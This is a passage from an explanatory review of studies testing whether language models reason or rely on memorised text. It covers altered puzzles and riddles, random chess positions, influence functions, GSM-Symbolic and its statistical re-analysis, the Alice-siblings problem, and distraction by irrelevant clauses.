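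They cannot, and the proof uses the remainders when the three counts are divided by 3. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two. Lowering a count by one has the same effect on its remainder as raising it by two, so all three remainders change by the same amount, modulo 3. They start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different from each other. If every chameleon had the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero and their remainders would be equal.

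The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes", but it did so by adapting the remainder argument from the original puzzle. It showed that the usual obstacle was absent, without describing these simple meetings.

All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the unpuzzles than on the original puzzles. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75% to 20%, o1's from 87% to 60%, and that of o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, from 88% to 74%. The researchers also read o1's 97 unpuzzle solutions and found material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of them. In 22 of those 38, o1 reproduced nearly the whole original solution and gave a wrong answer.

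To test whether the models could handle the easy logic at all, the researchers had two models rewrite 64 unpuzzles with short answers in a different setting, then checked the new versions. For example, the chameleons became football fans who change teams when they meet.

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
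| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better in the new settings, which kept the same logic, so resemblance to a famous puzzle seems to have caused some of the failures. GPT-4o improved by 19 points and o3 by only 5, or about three puzzles. On this subset, o3 did no worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. The models still made some errors in the new settings, so memory of the famous text cannot account for every failure.

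### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models and on people. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The researchers call altered riddles like this "riddle riddles". They wrote 30 pairs and put each question ten times to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They report that none of the models used its extended reasoning mode. A hundred adults each answered six of the questions.

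| | Real riddles | Riddle riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models and people tended to make opposite mistakes. Models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of the riddle riddles they got wrong, while people had taken the question literally in 57.6% of the real riddles they got wrong.

To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost verbatim. The researchers then checked whether a model that recalled a riddle more closely did better on that riddle and worse on its pair. The answer to both was yes. For each standard deviation of extra recall, the odds of a correct answer to the real riddle were 1.43 times as high, and the odds on its altered pair were 0.76 times as high. (The odds are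 the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.)

This is unusually direct evidence that memorised text can both raise a score and cause errors. The effects are moderate, though, compared with the 34-point gap between the models' average accuracy on real riddles (85%) and altered ones (51%). Starting from those averages, one standard deviation of extra recall would raise accuracy on a real riddle to about 89% and lower it on the altered version to about 44%. Word-for-word recall probably understates the role of memory, since a model may know a riddle's answer without knowing its exact wording.

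But models that had memorised a riddle did not always get the altered version wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised the same number of riddles by this measure, yet Claude's accuracy fell from 98% on the real riddles to 35% on the altered ones, while Gemini's fell only from 96% to 86%. On average, models looked for a trick in 83% of answers to real riddles and 50% of answers to altered ones. Changing a few words therefore changed the approach in many cases, which would not happen if the models responded only to the general look of a riddle.

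Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the models were reasonable to expect a trick, since nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains one. They answer that, reasonable or not, the models did not check whether the question needed a trick. Their answer seems right about the errors, but it concerns how a model chooses an approach, not how it carries the approach out. A model may also choose better when it writes out its reasoning before answering, which this experiment did not test.

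### Chess positions that no game would produce

In riddles, it is hard to tell how unfamiliar a new question is. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used chess because large databases of games show which positions people have written about and played. They built three sets of 500 positions:

- *Familiar* positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games.
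- *Intermediate* positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not occur in the database.
- *Unfamiliar* positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The researchers measured move quality with a chess program, but they put more weight on a simpler measure, the share of illegal moves, because good moves may be harder to find in an unusual position while the rules stay the same.

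| Illegal moves | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

(The models gave each move in two notations. The GPT-5 rows use the second, which gave similar results.)

When the models do little reasoning, they evidently don't apply the rules reliably on strange boards, so they fail to carry a procedure over to new cases. It is harder to determine how much of this failure is due to unfamiliarity, because the researchers could not change how familiar the positions were without changing them in other ways.

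The most important difference between the familiar and unfamiliar positions is how often the player to move is in check, meaning that an opposing piece attacks the king and only a move that ends the attack is legal. The player was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check but in only 0.9% of those where it was not. Check does not fully explain the other models' results. When GPT-4o was not in check, its rate of illegal moves still rose from 33% in intermediate positions to 52% in unfamiliar ones.

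Another problem with Claude's figure is that the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 40% of its answers on unfamiliar positions hit that limit. Without those answers, its rate of illegal moves was 54%. The researchers also didn't test people on the same positions. Pleiss and colleagues argue that people would follow the rules, and cite a simpler test in which chess players detected checks with an error rate under 1%, even in an unfamiliar notation.

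They also argue that chains of thought work mainly as "amplifiers of memorization", because each extra token of reasoning brought a smaller proportional gain in unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on an unfamiliar position and 3,400 on a familiar one, yet its moves were still much worse in the unfamiliar positions. But reasoning lowered its rate of illegal moves by 53 points in unfamiliar positions and by only 3 points in familiar ones, where it had little room to improve. If reasoning only retrieved memorised positions, it should not have helped this much with random boards.

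### Tracing answers back to documents

In all these experiments, researchers inferred the role of training text from a model's mistakes. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead estimated which documents had contributed to particular answers. They had access to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to their pre-training data.

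The obvious method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less probable, but nobody can afford to do that millions of times. Ruis and colleagues used *influence functions*, which estimate the result from a single trained model:

> influence of document *x* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*x*)

Here *f* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer, and *L*(*x*) is its prediction error on the document. ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights slightly raises a quantity fastest. The influence is positive if the changes that lower the error on the document also make the answer more probable. *H* describes how the error over all the training data curves as the weights change, and corrects for the effect of the other documents on the weights. *H* has to be approximated for models of this size.

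Researchers scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions asked for short calculations, the slope of a line between two points, or the solution of a linear equation. The researchers then looked for each question's answer in its 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones with the smaller model, and for 30% and 0% with the larger model.

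This wasn't simply because the sample lacked the answers. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents outside the 500 most influential that contained the result of a needed step, such as 7 − 4 = 3. The influential documents more often showed a method. For the larger model, documents that explained the slope formula, (*y*₂ − *y*₁) ÷ (*x*₂ − *x*₁), or implemented it in code were among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers, whereas the answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

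If similar wording produced that overlap, questions that only looked alike should show it too. Ruis and colleagues tested control questions that resembled the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such overlap. However, they think some of the overlap between the mathematical questions came from the layout of the solutions.

The study has a serious gap because it sampled only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pre-training data. The sample may have missed rare documents that most influenced the models' responses to the mathematical questions, and those documents might contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums, but they cannot rule it out. Their calculation also left out each network's attention heads and ignored the training after pre-training.

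Ruis and colleagues also chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, while McCoy and colleagues looked for tasks that would produce errors. A model could therefore use a general method for slopes and still favour common words when it decodes a rare cipher. The training data would still matter to a model with a general method, because a model that learns to calculate slopes from worked examples will probably learn better from more examples. The evidence from Ruis and colleagues suggests that, for these simple problems, the method needs to be common in the training text, but the particular numbers in the question do not.

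## What happens when only the names and numbers change?

If a model has learned a method, new names should not affect its accuracy, and new numbers should affect it only if they make the arithmetic harder. The Apple experiment, *GSM-Symbolic*, tested this on problems from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

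Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from the collection's test set and turned each into a template. Annotators marked the names and numbers that could change, listed the permitted values, and wrote down any conditions, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. Software filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 variants, or 50 versions of the 100-question test. The researchers confirmed that the original values still gave the original answers, read ten random variants of each template, and re-examined any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

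Each of the 25 models saw eight worked examples before every question and wrote out its steps. A selection of the results:

| Model | Original 100 problems | Variants, average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92% | 88.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the scores on the 50 variants of the test. When only the names changed, the original score was close to the middle of the range. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did, and made it vary more from one version of the test to another. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. But in their results, GPT-4o's score barely changed and o1-mini did slightly better on the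 variants.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened the problems. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 6 + 25 = $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the total 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24. A second takes 25% off bills above $10, leaving $18. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 81% to 63% with one extra clause and to 38% with two, while GPT-4o's fell from 95% to 94% and then 88%. They took the steepening decline as a sign that models don't reason formally. However, longer problems give any fallible method more chances to go wrong, and o1-preview did no worse on them (93%, 95% and 94%).

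### Is the fall larger than chance?

Gemma2-9B's best score on the 50 versions of the test was more than 12 points above its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this gap was revealing because the reasoning steps were always the same, but chance alone could produce a gap that large on a test of 100 questions. If a model had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best of 50 would typically beat the worst by about 18. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, so they varied less than they would under this assumption.

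The score on the original problems is also uncertain, since it comes from a single test. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued that the comparison had ignored this uncertainty. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. But they reject those assumptions, arguing that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the names in it, instead of succeeding with some fixed probability. As with the token-bias tests, a model that falls short of this ideal could still have a sound method.

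Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the experiment again on 20 of the open-weight models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Their analysis treats the 50 variants of a problem as related. If a model fails all 50 variants of one hard problem, it has failed one hard problem, and counting this as 50 independent failures would exaggerate the evidence. They therefore used a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty and estimates one further effect shared by all of them:

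> log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for this template + effect of being a variant

They repeated the calculation 2,000 times to see how much the estimated effect depended on which 100 problems Apple had picked. Each time, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They called the effect significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

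By this standard, 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. But with 20 tests, about one false positive is likely even if changing names and numbers affects no model. After the usual correction for multiple tests, only Phi-2's drop, from 60% to 40%, remained significant.

The other models may also have been affected. In Długosz and colleagues' results, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average fall across all 20 was 5.3 points. The 19 drops are not independent evidence, because every model took the same 100 original problems, which may have happened to contain easy numbers. But a test with only 100 templates can easily miss a real effect of this size. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score, for example, fell 7 points, but the drop was not statistically significant.

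The new run also casts doubt on some of the original figures. The Apple table lists the same score on the variants, 25.6%, for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although they had scored 50% and 33% on the original problems. Gemma-7b's resulting drop of 24 points is the largest in the table, but Długosz and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.3 points. The two versions of Llama-3-8B also share a score, so one of them appears to gain nearly 14 points, whereas Długosz and colleagues found that it lost 8. Copying errors seem the most likely explanation, although differences in software or model versions may have contributed.

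### Larger numbers

A model can choose the right method and still get the arithmetic wrong, for example by working out that a problem calls for 78 × 20 and then writing 1,460 instead of 1,560. The dispute over reasoning is mainly about choosing the method, so a fair test has to keep the arithmetic equally hard when the numbers change.

*GSM-Symbolic* did not quite do this, because Mirzadeh and colleagues widened the ranges of numbers slightly to get enough valid variants. They judged the change too small to matter. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of problems and found that those in the variants were clearly larger. The share of numbers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets.

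To find out how much this mattered, they calculated a digit load for each problem:

> γ = Σ log₁₀ *n*

The sum runs over every whole number *n* that the problem gives in digits. The logarithm rises by 1 whenever a number becomes ten times larger, so γ roughly tracks the total number of digits. Suppose a grower picks 16 melons, gives away 3, keeps 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. She earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18, and the digit load is

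> log₁₀ 16 + log₁₀ 3 + log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀ 2 ≈ 1.20 + 0.48 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 2.58

If the numbers are 160, 35, 47 and 20 instead, the steps are the same and she earns (160 − 35 − 47) × 20 = $1,560. The digit load rises to 2.20 + 1.54 + 1.67 + 1.30 ≈ 6.72.

For Phi-2, each extra unit of digit load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76. The second melon problem has 4.14 more units than the first, which would cut the odds to about a third (0.76⁴·¹⁴ ≈ 0.32). If Phi-2 solved the first problem 60% of the time, it would solve the second about 32% of the time. Digit load is a crude measure because it ignores fractions and numbers written as words, and treats 100 + 100 as harder than 97 + 86.

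Długosz and colleagues then added digit load to their statistical model and re-estimated the effect of being a variant. The table shows the odds of a correct answer on a variant relative to the original, where 1 means no difference.

| Model | Before allowing for digit load | After | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
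| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |

Larger numbers therefore account for the statistical significance of the effect in half of the eight models, but not for the whole effect. Gemma-2b's result lost significance even though its odds ratio hardly changed, because it had been only moderately clear to begin with.

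Mirzadeh and colleagues had some evidence that arithmetic was not the main problem. They found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But the gap grows when a solution has several calculations. With four, the chance of getting all of them right is 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants, a difference of 2.3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that this model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points, and Długosz and colleagues measured a fall of 3.4, so arithmetic errors could explain anything from under a third to about two thirds of the fall.

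A more direct way to separate arithmetic from method is to let a computer do the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the eight worked examples as short Python programs, so that the model wrote a program and the computer ran it. Phi-2 then scored 63% on the original problems and 67% on the variants. Without the programs, its score had fallen by 20 points on the variants, the largest drop in the experiment. Phi-2 could evidently choose the right operations about as well with the new names and numbers as with the old ones.

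Arithmetic may not be the whole explanation, because some models recovered after much smaller changes. In the first experiment, Gemma-2-9b scored 69% on the originals and 61% on the variants. When the researchers reworded the worked examples and added headings for the given quantities and the quantity to find, it scored 72% on the originals and 71% on the variants. Długosz and colleagues can explain the original fall in Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral only by a reliance on patterns learned from training data, though they concede that extreme sensitivity to formatting is also possible. Either way, a few headings in the examples could not have taught Gemma-2-9b how to solve the variants, so it must already have had a method that it did not reliably use with the original format.

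### Were the original problems too familiar?

One way to check whether contamination inflated the original scores is to write new problems of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of over a thousand problems that matches GSM8K in style and difficulty. They did not release it, to keep it out of training data. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting to the old ones. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have a larger gap between their scores on the two sets.

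These results support contamination as a partial explanation, mainly for weaker models. The leading models of 2024 are unlikely to have owed their scores to memorised answers, because every problem in GSM1k was new.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Much stronger evidence of instability comes from a problem with one-digit numbers. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on four versions of this question. The versions differed only in the values of *N* and *M*, none of which was above 7.

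GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. The pattern was similar whether the prompt asked it to think carefully or to give only a number. The success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied widely between versions, and most other models of 2024 answered fewer than 40% correctly overall. This result differs from the *GSM-Symbolic* result because GPT-4 answered each version 60 times. The standard error of each success rate is therefore at most 6.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a change from near 0% to near 100%. Large numbers can't explain it either, since the only calculation is to add one.

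The researchers also tested whether the models lacked some skill that the problem requires. They kept the opening sentence and matched the numbers, but changed the question in three ways:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (*N*, which tests family relations)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (*N* + *M*, which adds a sum)
- How many girls are there in total? (*M* + 1, which requires counting Alice as a girl)

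The models did well on all three control questions, and most of the large swings in accuracy disappeared. The question about girls is especially useful because it has the same answer as the original problem. A model that answers it reliably can read the numbers, work out that Alice is a girl and add one. The original problem also requires seeing the family from the brother's side, where Alice is one of the sisters. The control questions don't test that step, so it may simply be hard for these models. But difficulty alone should lower accuracy by about the same amount in every version, so it does not explain why success depended so heavily on which small numbers appeared.

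This is a large token-level effect by the definition used here. It is evidence against GPT-4 having a portable method for this problem. GPT-4 may still have had some method, since some of its correct answers came with correct reasoning. As in the letter-counting example, a model's working may leave two answers (*M* and *M* + 1) almost equally likely, so that a weak association with particular numbers decides between them. The experiment does not show where the association comes from.

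Later results are harder to interpret because newer models may have seen the problem in training. Nezhurina and colleagues published it in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved nearly all versions of it, even with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on a similar problem about both Alice and Bob that was not yet public. The researchers suspected that the published problem had entered Claude's training data. To test whether training on the problem could produce this pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. The model went from nearly 0% to high scores on the Alice problem and the Bob version, but still failed the problem with both. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't show that it happened.

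Nezhurina and colleagues therefore tested reasoning models on problems less likely to have appeared in training data, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 solved 97% of MATH-500, a test of much harder school mathematics, but averaged only 59% on the friends problem, and its scores still varied widely between versions of the problem. Of two 32-billion-parameter models built on the same Qwen 2.5 family, s1.1-32B scored 70% and a distilled version of R1 scored 0.3%, although the distilled model did better on MATH-500. This gap suggests that the failure depends on details of training rather than on a general limit of language models. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the harder set of problems, and their scores varied only slightly between versions, but the researchers could not check the models' training data for similar problems.

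The experiment uses only closely related problems, all with the answer *M* + 1. It shows that a model can be very unstable on a simple problem, but not how often this happens across problems in general. The hundred templates of *GSM-Symbolic* are more informative on that question, and the stronger models' performance barely changed on them.

### New stories for newer models

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, repeated the comparison at Oracle with 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.1. They ran GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at two levels of reasoning effort each, which gave 14 sets of results. They also rewrote the story of each problem while keeping the numbers and the answer. For example, a problem about a plague became one about a rumour. People checked every rewritten problem.

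| Change to the problem | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.2 points |
| New names and numbers (*GSM-Symbolic*) | 2.4 points |
| New story | 4.0 points |
| New story as well as new names and numbers | 8.3 points |

Changing only the names and numbers had a small effect on these models. Accuracy fell 2.4 points, from about 97% on the original problems to near 95%, although the number of errors nearly doubled. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.9 points and GPT-5 with medium reasoning lost 1.3, but GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning lost 5.2, more than it lost with minimal reasoning. Newer models and longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the loss.

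The larger falls with new stories are harder to interpret because Singh and colleagues filtered out easy problems. They gave each rewritten problem to three other models. If those models agreed, the researchers treated the problem as potentially easy and kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original. This leaves a larger share of problems that models are likely to fail. The size of the fall depends heavily on the filter. At the strictest setting, which removes every problem the three models agreed on, accuracy on the combined changes fell by about 28% relative to the original score, compared with 8.5% for the new stories with new names and numbers at the setting used in the table.

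Some new stories also changed the steps needed to solve the problem. In one version, Arjun has $1,100 and spends all but $11 on crackers and pretzels. In another, Priya spends her money on fruit and vegetables and has 1% of it left. The final calculation is the same, but the second version first requires converting a percentage into dollars. Models sometimes lost track of the extra condition. Other errors look more like responses to surface cues. For example, when a problem mixed cents and dollars, a model might treat $1,200 as $12. These errors affect how a model sets up the problem, so they are better evidence about its method than a multiplication error would be.

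The researchers also found direct signs of memorisation. When rewriting accidentally changed a problem's numbers and made the old answer wrong, models sometimes gave that answer anyway. The age of a test also seemed to matter. Rewriting lowered accuracy by about 5% on part of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks from 2022. It made almost no difference on LogicBench, from 2024, and none on NLR-BIRD, released in November 2025. Three tests on different subjects can't establish a trend, but one would expect this pattern if familiarity with the original problems causes part of the drop in accuracy.

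## What happens when irrelevant information is added?

In a typical school problem, every number is needed for the solution. A model trained on such problems can do well by using every number it finds. Adding an irrelevant fact can reveal this, but changing the names and values won't.

### One extra sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, inserted an irrelevant sentence just before the question in 100 problems from GSM8K. They varied whether the sentence was about the subject of the problem, which people it mentioned, and the size of the number in it. This produced 58,052 altered problems, and they used a sample of 4,000 for the tests. They checked by hand that the added sentences didn't change the answers.

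In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, and a shopper wants enough for a year. She needs six bars, which cost $48. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every 10 months. With that sentence included, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 family, made different mistakes depending on the prompt. When the prompt showed it how to break a problem into smaller questions, the model wrote that the shopper bought soap every 10 months and answered $960. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, it left out the 10 but multiplied $8 by 12 months and answered $96. An irrelevant sentence can evidently cause an error even when the model doesn't use its number.

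With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on the altered ones. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the same subject as the problem (63.1%) than when it was on another subject (80.7%), while the size of the number in the added sentence mattered less. Some of the fall may come from how Shi and colleagues selected the problems, since they kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. If a model had solved a problem by luck, almost any change to the text could make it fail.

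One of the off-topic sentences gave somebody's shoe size in a problem about fairground tickets. Irrelevant information also lowers the accuracy of some children and adults, but no sensible reader would use a shoe size to work out how many tickets to buy. Off-topic sentences still lowered the model's accuracy by 14 points, so it was failing to ignore plainly irrelevant information.

The model could usually still find the right solution. Its accuracy on the altered problems was 72.4% with a single attempt, but rose to 88.1% when the researchers sampled 20 answers to each problem and took the most common one. The correct answer was among the 20 for 99.7% of the problems. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised the single-attempt score to 77.8%. The irrelevant sentence therefore made the model's method less reliable without removing it, much as improbable words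 did in the cipher experiments.

### Oliver's small kiwis

For the GSM-NoOp part of their study, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant clauses that were harder to dismiss. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

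| Model | Template variants | With a NoOp clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Phi-3-mini's often-quoted 65% drop matches the percentage-point difference between its score on the full GSM8K (83.7%) and its score with the added clauses.

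Greater length cannot explain these results. Adding two clauses that changed the calculation, as in the phone-call problem, lowered GPT-4o's score by only about 7 points and did not lower o1-preview's. Adding a single irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models' training problems contained only necessary information, and that similar remarks in those problems had called for subtraction. They also noticed that models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount. Such mistakes are consistent with both the surface and learned-procedure readings.

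The researchers then tested whether solved examples in the prompt would help. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause. This made no clear difference to some models, but others that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot. In another experiment, the eight examples came from different GSM-NoOp problems, and each solution ignored the problem's irrelevant clause. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

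### Would a sensible reader use the extra fact?

People usually mention things for a reason. If someone says that five kiwis were small and then asks how many Oliver has, a listener may suppose that the small ones don't count. Linguists call this inference *pragmatic* because it depends on what the speaker is likely to intend as well as on the literal words. On this explanation, many of the models' answers that were marked wrong are reasonable responses to badly written questions.

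How reasonable it is to treat the added information as relevant depends on the problem. It is most reasonable in one where a café sells sourdough loaves at $9 and muffins at $3. Someone buys ten of each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered 63 − 24 = $39. The question presents the donation as a condition, so a reader could reasonably think it was meant to affect the answer.

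The kiwi problem is less favourable to the models, because the question is how many kiwis there are, and small ones still count. Another problem hardly allows a charitable reading. Liam buys school supplies for $291, and the question is how much he should pay *now*, given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year.

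The experiment with solved examples also counts against a purely pragmatic explanation, at least for the small models. Eight examples solved without using the irrelevant clauses strongly suggest that this questioner includes facts for no reason. A person would probably learn from them to ignore such clauses, but Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 did not.

### A re-test with audited clauses

In 2026, independent testers tried to measure how much of the drop came from ambiguous clauses. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 1,000 template variants, ten from each of Apple's 100 templates. Apple had released those variants but not the GSM-NoOp problems, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new irrelevant clause for each variant, based on Apple's three published examples. They removed the problems with malformed clauses, which left 945.

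On these problems, the re-test reproduced the drop that Apple had reported. The testers then used another model, GPT-5.5, to classify each added clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It classified only 117 of the 945 clauses (12.4%) as irrelevant. On those 117, accuracy was between 0 and 2 percentage points lower with the added clause than without it, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

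The clauses that passed included a 15% discount for anyone buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the customer buys fewer. The rejected ones included a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets were actually worth two points instead of three. That remark probably changes the total, so a model that used it would have been marked wrong for a correct answer. Such faulty problems inflate the drop on the unaudited set but provide no evidence about reasoning.

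GPT-4o's drop nearly disappeared because of the choice of clauses. Improvements in newer models cannot explain the change, since the testers used a version from the time of the original study. The result also counts against the simplest form of the surface reading, in which any stray number or mention of a discount enters the calculation. The models did not use such numbers when the text made it clear that they did not apply.

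### How much did the audit remove?

The main weakness of the re-test is that a language model decided which clauses were fair. If GPT-5.5 misreads a clause the same way the tested models do, it will label the clause ambiguous and remove it, whether or not people would find it confusing. The remaining problems will then be easy for models.

Some of the decisions suggest that this happened. In a problem about a later month, GPT-5.5 accepted a remark that a worker had taken three unpaid days off in February. It rejected a remark that some goods had been on sale for €12 each the month before. Both remarks describe the past, and neither obviously affects a question about the present. The rejected one closely resembles the remark about last year's prices that misled o1-preview. An audit that removes such remarks may remove real model errors along with bad questions.

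Claude Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and kept 36% of them, although it had written all of them to be irrelevant. The two auditors' agreement was poor by the usual measure, called kappa:

> κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it was 0.32. If this figure refers to decisions to keep or discard a clause, the low value mostly reflects the auditors' different standards. When one auditor keeps 12% of clauses and the other keeps 36%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.40, even if the second auditor keeps every clause the first one does. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on Claude's larger selection, so the result does not depend entirely on GPT-5.5's strictness. But Claude was judging clauses it had written, and it was also one of the models tested.

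The sample is also small. If an irrelevant clause caused an error in 2.5% of problems, a sample of 117 would still have about a 5% chance of containing no such errors (0.975¹¹⁷ ≈ 0.05). If it caused two errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The uncertainty is greater because many of the problems share a template. The results from the audited set therefore make a 30-point drop on clauses of this kind very unlikely, but a drop of several points is still possible.

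No one can tell how many of Apple's clauses would have passed the audit either, because Mirzadeh and colleagues did not explain how they wrote or checked them. A similar average drop does not prove that the two sets contain similar clauses. A better test would have people judge the clauses without seeing any model's answers, then test the models on the clauses that nearly everyone considers irrelevant. Until then, the drop on the original GSM-NoOp problems is a poor measure of how often models fail to ignore irrelevant facts, and the drop on the audited problems may underestimate it.

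### When the structure determines what matters

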